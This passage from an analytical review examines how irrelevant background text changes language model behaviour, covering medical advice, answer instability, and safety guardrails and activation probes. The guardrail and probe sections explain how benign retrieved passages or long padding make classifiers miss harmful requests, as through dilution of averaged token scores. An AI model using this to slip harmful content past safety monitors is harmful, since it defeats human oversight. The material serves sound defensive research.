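| Patient's wording | 84.4 | 78.7 |

Rewriting the questions in patients' wording raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the models answered with a letter and lowered it by about 2 points when they answered in prose. Both differences are small, which is encouraging for these models, but the rewrites contained no irrelevant background.

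The answer format had a much larger effect on the four clear emergencies. With patients' wording, the models recommended less urgent care than an emergency department visit in 21% of cases when they chose a lettered option and in 50% when they wrote prose. All of these prose answers still advised the patient to see a doctor within 48 hours, and many said to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or a symptom returned. The scoring had to assign each answer to a single category, even when the advice was conditional. The same scoring problem may have inflated the shifts that Gourabathina and colleagues measured, since advice to stay at home unless the rash spreads could count as either home care or a visit.

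### When members of the public use the models

None of these experiments involved a person seeking advice, but a randomised study by Bean and colleagues did, with 1,298 members of the public. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, while participants who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) names the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024.

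The 60-point gap is far larger than any average loss on MedDistractQA, but it doesn't measure only the effect of real input. The second figure scores the participants' conclusions, and a participant can ignore a correct suggestion or pick the wrong one from a list. Participants may also have left out a decisive symptom. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* attributes much of the problem to the models' failure to ask about missing information.

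Recorded conversations would allow researchers to divide the gap. Let A₁ be the model's accuracy on the full written scenario, A₂ its accuracy on the participants' messages with any missing facts put back, A₃ its accuracy on the messages as typed, and A₄ the participants' own accuracy at the end. Then

A₁ − A₄ = (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₃) + (A₃ − A₄).

A₁ − A₂ is the accuracy lost to background and informal wording. A₂ − A₃ is the accuracy lost to omissions, and A₃ − A₄ is the accuracy lost between a model's answer and the person reading it. The two published percentages are A₁ and A₄, so they determine only the total loss.

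Older exam-based tests show that models can do worse when information is missing. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) removed parts of the patient's history, examination or test results from MedQA questions, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the models that did worse without the history. GPT-4o coped better with missing details but was easily swayed by a confident outside opinion, which, when wrong, is counterfactual text rather than background.

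The MedDistractQA results allow a rough guess at the share due to background. General open models lost an average of 11 points on the nonliteral version. If Bean and colleagues' models lost as much to background, it would explain less than a fifth of the 60 points. If they lost about 4 points, as the proprietary models did, it would explain about one fifteenth. The true share could be larger because a real conversation can contain many irrelevant remarks instead of one, but it would have to be several times larger for background to be the main reason that people with a capable model still missed the diagnosis.

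## Whether everyday background does the damage: safety classifiers

The medical tests used sentences written to distract, but the text around a query that reaches a guardrail usually wasn't written for that purpose. In retrieval-augmented generation, it is whatever the search returned. Added context is also less likely to change the correct verdict than the correct diagnosis, since harmless documents seldom affect whether something is safe.

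### Five Wikipedia passages

She and colleagues collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks. For each query, a keyword search picked the five best matches from about 28 million Wikipedia passages of at least 1,000 characters. A fixed template began with an instruction to answer from the documents and the model's own knowledge, followed by the five passages and then the query. Five guardrails judged every query with and without these additions. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this job. The other two were OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers turned into guardrails by giving them Llama Guard's instructions. All five ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so few of the flips should be due to chance.

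On average, 10.9% of the verdicts flipped, ranging from 3% to 24% across the guardrails. Every query was harmful, so any change from "unsafe" to "safe" was a negative flip. These made up 72% of the flips. The share of harmful queries that the guardrails let through rose by 7.3 percentage points.

These averages hide a large difference between guardrails. If f is a guardrail's flip rate and ν is the share of its flips that are negative, the share of harmful queries it misses rises by

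fν − f(1 − ν) = f(2ν − 1).

With a flip rate of 10.9% and a negative-flip share of 72%, the formula gives 4.8 points instead of 7.3. Most of the discrepancy comes from Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three versions, which had the highest flip rate (24%) and the highest share of negative flips (about 90%). By the formula, it missed about 19 more harmful queries per hundred. The 72% is a plain average of five shares, so it gives Llama Guard 4 no more weight than a guardrail that rarely flipped.

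She and her colleagues also tested the guardrails on responses. Eight language models wrote 54,179 answers to the queries with documents. Each guardrail judged every answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its five passages. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped, with a range of 5% to 15%. The answers had no reference labels, so the researchers read 30 flips per guardrail and judged 96 of the 150 (64%) to be negative. They also judged ten flips per guardrail on answers to harmless queries.

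| Guardrail | Negative flips, answers to harmful queries | Negative flips, answers to harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22 of 30 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 23 of 30 | 3 of 10 |

The samples are small, but on answers to harmful queries, adding the documents seems to have corrected Llama Guard 3's outputs more often than it made them wrong. If 64% of all output flips were negative, accuracy on these answers fell by only about 2.4 points, much less than one might expect from the flip rate.

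A guardrail's stability on queries was also a poor predictor of its stability on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five on queries but the most stable Llama Guard on answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable on queries but the least stable on answers.

### One passage or ten

Most of the flips appeared with just one passage. Going from one passage to eight raised GPT-oss-20B's flip rate on answers from 12.4% to 15.5%, while the other guardrails' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points as passages were added. She et al. conclude that the amount of text is unlikely to be the main cause.

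A likely reason is that the first passage changes the input the guardrail receives from a short, blunt request to a long document with a question at the end. Further passages only make the document longer. But the template's instruction to answer from the documents is added with the first passage. The experiment does not include the template without passages, so some of the flips may come from the instruction.

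The flip rate also doesn't show that more of the flips on harmful queries are misses when there are more passages. Between one passage and ten, the share of these flips that were negative, meaning that a correct verdict became a miss, rose from 50.4% to 75.1% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55.1% to 94.7% for Llama Guard 4. At 55.1%, misses and corrections nearly cancel, and the net increase in misses is about a tenth of the flip rate. At 94.7%, it is nearly nine tenths. One passage is enough to change many of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, but with more passages a much larger share of the changes are misses.

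The researchers then replaced the search results with five random passages from the same collection. Flip rates on queries fell for Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models, but rose for Llama Guard 4 and slightly for Llama Guard 2. Flip rates on answers fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every guardrail except GPT-oss-120B. A passage on the query's subject therefore tends to distract a little more than an unrelated one, as on-topic sentences did in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Replacing the keyword search with one that matches by meaning lowered most flip rates, but many flips remained.

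Randomly drawn passages also caused flips, so an experimenter's choice of harmful text can't explain these results. Critics of added-context tests could fairly object that all the passages came from Wikipedia, which may not resemble a company's own documents, and that real harmful requests may be less blunt than those in benchmarks.

### The pull towards "safe"

A guardrail also has to let harmless queries through, so She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, drawn from two benchmarks. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only 33% of these flips introduced false alarms, and the rest corrected them. Going by these averages, the false alarm rate fell by roughly 5 percentage points.

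Harmless documents thus made the guardrails more likely to output "safe" whether or not the query was harmful. The paper calls this a benign-context bias and suggests that guardrails may either associate encyclopedia text with safe content or default to "safe" when the extra material makes them uncertain. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

This bias can raise a guardrail's overall accuracy even as it lets more harmful queries through. Suppose a service receives 10,000 queries with documents attached, and 100 of the queries are harmful. At the average rates, the guardrail would miss about seven more harmful queries but raise about 475 fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy would rise. This assumes that all 9,900 harmless queries sound as dangerous as the ones in the test. Most real ones don't, so they would cause few false alarms to begin with, and the true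 gain would be much smaller. Gourabathina and colleagues found a similar problem in medical advice, where accuracy stayed the same while more patients were wrongly told they could stay at home.

The pull toward one verdict is much weaker when guardrails judge answers. Of the 200 output flips that the researchers read, 93 (46.5%) went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the two directions were nearly balanced. The paper says that documents frequently cause output guardrails to miss harmful content they had flagged before, but that describes only some of the negative flips. Only 73 of the 200 flips were corrections, so at least 20 of the changes to "unsafe" must have been new false alarms.

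### More reasoning, revised prompts and bare queries

She and colleagues tried two general remedies. They first let the GPT-oss models reason for longer. This lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on answers. It also reduced the share of negative flips on queries, although they still outnumbered the positive ones. The smaller GPT-oss-20B used up its token allowance while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases, so they left it out of the results.

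They also rewrote the instructions to tell each guardrail to ignore any retrieved passages in a message. The flip rate fell slightly for three of the five guardrails on queries and for all five on answers. On queries, the share of negative flips rose for four of the five.

A larger share of negative flips can cancel the benefit of fewer flips. Suppose adding documents flips a guardrail's verdict on 10% of harmful queries, and 70% of those flips are negative, meaning the verdict goes from correct to incorrect. The guardrail's miss rate then rises by 4 percentage points, because it newly misses 7% of harmful queries and newly catches 3%. If new instructions lower the flip rate to 8% but raise the negative share to 80%, the miss rate rises by 4.8 points.

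A company can avoid much of the problem on queries by checking them before its software adds any documents, as the guardrails did in the baseline condition. It would need a separate check to screen the documents. Checking queries first doesn't help when users paste long documents into their own messages, because no software has recorded where the request begins and ends.

### Much longer inputs

Ten of the Wikipedia passages total at least 10,000 characters, or perhaps 1,700 words. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words, made by placing safe and unsafe samples inside neutral Wikipedia text. They dropped any passage that even one of a set of guardrails had marked unsafe. Across 15 guardrails (two of which they counted in both a strict and a loose setting), the share of unsafe samples caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest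 and longest inputs. The share of safe samples correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe samples caught by five of them.

| Guardrail | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
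| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Both Llama Guards missed many of the harmful samples they had caught in shorter inputs once the length reached 1,000 words, which seems to conflict with the finding that adding more passages changes few additional verdicts. The position of the harmful text may partly explain the difference. She and colleagues' template always puts the query last, after the word "Question", while Chen and colleagues also placed samples at the beginning and in the middle, where nothing marks them as the part to judge.

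Longer inputs could be harder to classify because of their length or because of dilution, meaning the unsafe part makes up a smaller share of the input. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of long inputs entirely from copies of an unsafe sample. The detection rate fell from 85% to 68% as these inputs grew, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the sample was surrounded by Wikipedia text. Length alone therefore lowered detection by about 18 points, compared with about 51 for length and dilution together, so most of the loss came from dilution.

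### How an average loses a signal

Dilution is easiest to see in a classifier that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores. Take a filter that marks a message as urgent if its average score is above 0. A short message has 20 tokens about a burst pipe, which score +4 each, and ten ordinary tokens, which score −1. The average is

(20 × 4 − 10 × 1) / 30 = 2.33,

so the filter marks it urgent. Now the sender pastes in a tenancy agreement of 970 ordinary tokens. The pipe is still leaking, but the average becomes

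(20 × 4 − 980 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.90,

and the filter treats the message as routine. For a message of n tokens in total, the average is 100/n − 1, which reaches zero at 100 tokens. Any message longer than that gets the wrong label.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids this, because the maximum stays at +4 however long the agreement is. The cost is more false alarms. If each ordinary token has a small chance ε of scoring above the threshold by mistake, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a routine message of n tokens is

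1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 10,000, this gives the following rates.

| Tokens in a routine message | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% on inputs of a million tokens, ε would have to be about one in 100 million. The scores of neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together, so the actual false-alarm rate should grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

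*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a compromise for probes, which averages the scores within a short moving window and takes the highest average. With a ten-token window, the passage about the pipe still scores +4 if its 20 tokens are consecutive. A window with one stray token at +4 and nine at −1 averages −0.5 and causes no alarm. The average rises above zero only if at least three tokens in the window score +4.

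Another method is to learn how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attention probe, in which a trained component assigns these weights and the classifier uses the weighted average. This delays dilution but does not prevent it. In the 1,000-token message, the filter's score stays above zero if each token about the pipe gets more than 12.25 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a million-token message, the ratio would have to exceed about 12,500, and nothing in a training set of short messages would train the probe to produce a ratio that large.

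The maximum's advantage over the average doesn't always grow with length, but it did for Mistral-Nemo in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which compares the two methods on detecting false statements in long answers. Its lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points as the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but both methods also became more accurate. A longer answer can contain more false statements, so the added text is partly evidence, whereas the tenancy agreement is all background.

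### Probes trained on short inputs and tested on long ones

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into these problems while building a filter for Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model already computes while reading the prompt. According to the paper, it uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model classify the same prompt.

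The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, and set each probe's threshold using only short inputs. They then tested the probes on ordinary coding requests and harmful requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. Few users send inputs that long, so the results show what can happen at the extreme rather than a typical loss.

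The table gives error rates in percent. The first six rows are probes, and the last two are language models that classified the prompts directly.

| Classifier | Harmful missed, short | Harmful missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Highest value of a running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 13.6 |
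| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 15.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The probes failed much as the urgent-message filter does. In long inputs, the plain average missed nearly everything it should have caught, and learned weights helped only a little. MultiMax, which adds up the highest token scores found by several learned scoring rules, missed almost nothing, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 7.8%. A version with twice as many scoring rules gave false alarms on 82% of the long ordinary requests. The window probe, which uses learned weights within each window, kept both kinds of error low, and the researchers chose it for further tests.

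Almost none of this was visible in the errors on short inputs, where the attention probe did slightly better than the plain average and about as well as the window probe. Even with long inputs included, its overall test error was only 3.5%. That score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, and the attention probe raised hardly any false alarms.

The sixth row suggests that the attention probe's design didn't cause its high miss rate. When the training data included long inputs, the same kind of probe missed 1.3% of the long harmful requests instead of 87.9%. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for such long inputs don't all fit in the chips' memory at once. The window probe came close to the same miss rate without long training examples.

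Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs based on the maximum. The best one had a slightly lower overall error than the window probe, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the search used some long inputs to score candidates, its result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short inputs alone.

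### Other reasons why a probe may not transfer

A classifier can fail on long inputs even when they contain no background. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a guardrail that stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected short prompts. It compares a language model's activations at the last token of a new prompt with those of the stored prompts, then classifies the new prompt using the labels of the nearest ones. Ronchetti measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, and guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over two language models, AUROC fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000.

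In those long prompts, the harmful topic ran through the whole text, so there was little background to dilute it. A second component that read only the first 256 tokens scored 0.81 and 0.76 on them with the two models, far better than the component that read everything. The activations had shifted with length, so the short stored examples no longer resembled the long prompts. Replacing them with longer examples raised the score to 0.722. Ronchetti then also scored the text at every 256th token and averaged the two highest values, which raised the overall score to 0.828. Pasted documents both lengthen an input and dilute its harmful content, so both effects can impair a deployed guardrail at once.

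Probes can also fail on short inputs if the prompts come from a new source. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections but fell sharply on unseen collections, in some cases almost to zero. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of malicious prompts and certain alarming words, and they often flagged harmless questions like how to kill a Python process. The language models whose activations the probes used classified the unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly when asked directly, so the information needed to classify them was available in the models.

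### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

That difference is a reason to combine the two. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe reads every prompt and gives it a score s. Two thresholds then decide what happens:

- if s ≤ t₀, the prompt counts as harmless;
- if s ≥ t₁, it counts as harmful;
- if t₀ < s < t₁, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides.

When the cascade passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, it had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. Passing on 8% of equally long prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash, so the one-fiftieth figure presumably comes from a cascade that passes on fewer or shorter prompts. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

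A cascade catches the probe's mistakes only when the probe's confidence is low, and dilution can produce mistakes with high confidence. Suppose the urgent-message filter sends the language model every message with an average score between −0.5 and 0.5. The message about the burst pipe falls in that range when it is between 67 and 200 tokens long. With the whole tenancy agreement attached, it scores −0.90, so the filter doesn't send it to the language model. A better language model wouldn't help with such messages, so the developer first has to fix how the probe combines token scores.

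## Whether more capable models outgrow the problem

Many of the losses described so far, on both arithmetic problems and medical questions, are smaller for stronger models. Adding background now changes average accuracy much less, so clean scores are a better guide to average accuracy with background. But answers to individual questions still change, in some cases drastically, and these changes don't show up in the average.

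### What length used to cost

Background makes inputs longer, and in 2024 extra length alone made strong models less accurate. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, on true-or-false questions that depend on two facts, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian, given that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. When padding stretched the text from about 250 tokens to 3,000, average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing scores 50%, so the models lost more than half of their margin over chance. Accuracy fell even when the padding contained only copies of the two relevant paragraphs and no irrelevant text.

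Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, checked whether models simply fail to find the relevant text. With filler that brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Filler made of blank spaces also did harm, costing Llama 48 points on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list. Larger commercial models coped better. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and none on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. (The Claude results are hard to trust, because the paper's text and table name different versions and two different tasks have identical scores.)

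Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. Llama still lost 19.6 points on GSM8K, and they concluded that length itself is harmful. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its retrieval test, accuracy fell 46 points when 32,000 tokens of filler were masked, but did not fall when the same filler was left visible. The loss may therefore come from the masking rather than the length. Neutral filler hardly affected four of the five small models in that study, although only one of the four kept its accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. Competing statements worded like the evidence cut accuracy to between 11% and 21%. However, looking up a fact is easier than reasoning, and some of the competing statements contradicted the evidence, so they were closer to counterfactual text than to background.

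A small test of a newer model also found little harm from length. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) applied Du and colleagues' padding method to GPT-oss-20B, using up to 63,000 tokens of prose without digits. The arithmetic failure rate stayed within a four-point range.

### Newer models and much longer inputs

Results for models released in 2026 are mixed, but most show small average changes. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks of real-world facts in very long inputs. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant but would matter if it were real. The type of distractor, such as essays or code, made no clear difference. The comparison starts at 200,000 tokens, so it doesn't measure any accuracy lost before that point.

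*General Decision Models* (2026) found clearer losses at much shorter lengths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and they did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle. Those tests partly measure whether a model can find a sentence, which it doesn't need to do when a user asks a complete question at the end of a message.

Removing background is a more direct test than adding it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested this with three Claude models, which had to return a particular exchange from a long conversation. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length without regard to content lowered Opus's score by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because the needed exchange remained in only 26% of cases. When the cuts removed only irrelevant text, the score fell by 0.060. If the background had harmed Opus much, its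 score should have risen. The score of Haiku, the smallest of the three, rose by 0.198, but with only 50 samples the gain could be due to chance.

### Measuring each question separately

Zhang and colleagues designed their pseudo-word experiment to detect gains and losses that cancel out in an average. They used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard open-ended questions, and SimpleQA Verified has short factual ones.

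They made ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and put them before the question as a separate message. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts, for 20 answers in each condition. Let sᵢ₀ be the chance that a model answers question i correctly without context, and sᵢⱼ the chance with context j. The average change for that question is

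Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢ₁₀)/10 − sᵢ₀.

For N questions, instability and worst-tail degradation are then

INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|)/N,

WTD = −(the average Δᵢ among the tenth of questions with the lowest Δᵢ).

Suppose a test has ten questions. Adding background lowers a model's chance of answering one question correctly from 90% to 40%, raises its chance on another from 30% to 80%, and leaves the other eight unchanged. Average accuracy stays the same, but INS is 10 points and WTD is 50.

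INS can still miss some changes because Δᵢ averages over the contexts first. If the model used to get a question right half the time, and five contexts make its answer certainly right while five make it certainly wrong, Δᵢ is zero.

Random sampling has the opposite effect and inflates both measures. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of 20 answers to the same input will differ by about 12.5 points on average. Taking the absolute value counts this difference as instability, and picking the worst tenth tends to select questions with unlucky samples. To estimate this noise floor, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which both sets of answers came from the no-context condition. They then subtracted the average result from the raw scores. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw INS was 4.6 and the floor 2.2, leaving 2.4. The raw WTD was 20.6 and the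 floor 10.6, so about half of each raw figure was noise.

The correction probably removes some real change too. For a true change d and a sampling error e,

average of |d + e| ≤ |d| + average of |e|,

so subtracting the full noise term gives at most |d|, and often less. One result shows the problem. INS should never be smaller than the size of the average change, yet for GPT-oss-120B on GPQA the corrected INS is 1.2 and the average change is −2.1. Zhang and colleagues also estimated WTD by choosing the worst questions from half of the answers and measuring the loss on the other half. This gave a higher WTD in 31 of 32 cases.

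### Stable scores and unstable answers

The table gives MMLU-Pro results in percentage points, with the noise floor subtracted from INS and WTD. The last column gives each model's highest WTD on any of the four benchmarks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average change | INS | WTD | Highest WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
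| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 34.4 |

Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4 on any of the four benchmarks, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also had the highest INS of all, 13.6, on GPQA. Mistral Large 3 had the highest WTD, also on GPQA, where its chance of a correct answer fell by an average of 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

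INS and the average change together show how much of the instability is harmful. If u is the total gain on questions that improved and d the total loss on questions that got worse, both divided by the number of questions, then INS = u + d and the average change is u − d. So

d = (INS − average change)/2.

For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, d is about 3.4 points and u about 1.3, so most of its instability was harmful. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, d is about 2.6 points and u about 11. These estimates are rough because the noise correction affects INS but not the average.

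Results on most questions hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of all the change. A user who asks one question will therefore probably see no effect from the background context, but answers to a few questions become much less reliable.

Newer or better-scoring models were not always steadier. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 had a higher clean score than the older GPT-4.1 but also a higher WTD. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 on three of the four benchmarks and did slightly worse on SimpleQA. The four models with the highest clean scores on MMLU-Pro are within 2.7 points of one another, but their WTD ranges from 10.0 to 26.2. A low WTD can also mean that a model had few correct answers to lose. GPT-4.1 has a WTD of only 5.4 on HLE, but its clean score there was just 3.8%.

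The same data partly support using clean scores to rank models. Adding the average changes to the clean scores leaves the order of the eight models unchanged on HLE and SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, two of the 28 pairs swap places (Kendall's τ is about 0.86). On GPQA, five pairs swap (τ = 0.64), mostly because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rises from sixth to second. A buyer could therefore choose reasonably well by clean score but still not know which model has the worst failures on individual questions.

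### What changes in an answer

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify GPT-5.4's errors on questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the errors that appeared with background were calculation errors. One question required calculating 22 / 2 + 9. Even without context, GPT-5.4 first answered 19, then worked out 20 in its explanation and switched to the correct option. With the invented words in front of the question, it again began with 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 is 19 and kept that answer.

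The improvements more often involved questions that the model had misread. When asked which vowel has no vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z without background and E, the correct answer, with it. The background was a string of invented words that couldn't have explained what a vowel is, so this improvement doesn't show understanding any more than the arithmetic error shows that the model can't add.

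The affected questions also differed from model to model. The correlation between two models' values of Δᵢ averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Sampling noise can hide a real correlation, so Zhang and colleagues compared two halves of each model's own answers to see how well its changes replicated. If ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities of two models' results, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ_A · ρ_B).

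On MMLU-Pro, the reliability of the full set of answers was at least 0.75 for every model. A true correlation of 0.30 would therefore have been measured as at least 0.22, so noise can't explain a correlation of zero.

This makes it hard to compile a list of fragile questions that works for every model. A company that upgrades its model may keep the same accuracy but get a new set of failures. Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes either. A model's uncertainty about the clean question modestly predicted their size (rank correlation 0.21), but not whether the background would help or hurt. Hong and colleagues similarly found that medical answers with narrow margins were the most likely to flip, but the sentences they used pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer, unlike random words.

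### Web pages, earlier turns and short strings

Users don't send chat assistants thousands of invented words, so these results could exaggerate the effect of ordinary text. *StabilityBench* (2026) makes this objection to random changes in general, and instead adds the kind of loosely related text that earlier turns leave in a conversation.

Zhang and colleagues tested more natural text on GPT-5.4, using MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Instability occurred with all three kinds they tried: 10,000 tokens of random web pages, a mixture of random real words and word fragments, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions. The earlier questions and answers produced the highest INS on both benchmarks, which is a concern for chat assistants because people often ask several unrelated things in one conversation. Invented words had the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on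 SimpleQA, so the main results overstate the worst losses from natural text on MMLU-Pro and understate them on SimpleQA.

Different kinds of context affected partly overlapping sets of questions. The correlation between their effects averaged 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so a test with one kind of background will find only some of the questions that another kind affects.

Text that resembles the task can lower average accuracy much more. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added irrelevant statements to five-step maths problems. Grok-3-Beta's reasoning steps were correct on 43% of the problems when one statement was added and on 19% when fifteen were added. The drop was steeper for problems with more steps. The model is from early 2025, and the statements were harder to ignore than a web page.

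Ten tokens of text (about three or four pseudo-words) were enough to make some answers measurably unstable. GPT-5.4's WTD kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. The questions affected also changed with length. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing with a short prefix takes little compute, but it won't identify the questions that fail after a long one.

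### Reasoning before answering

Six of the eight models in the main experiment answered without reasoning, and the other two used their lowest reasoning setting. This isolates the effect of the background but puts models that can reason at a disadvantage. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's clean accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 81.2% to 87.9%, and its INS and WTD fell sharply, nearly to GPT-5.5's level. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. Working through a calculation can expose a mistake, but a model has less to check when it recalls a wrong fact.

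Raising reasoning effort from medium to high didn't further reduce WTD for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, calculation errors had nearly disappeared from GPT-5.4's answers, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. More reasoning also made only a small difference to GPT-oss-120B's flip rate when that model served as a guardrail.

Background can also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before 400 math problems of International Mathematical Olympiad level.

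| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Points lost | Reduction in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 9.8 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 6.7 | 43% |
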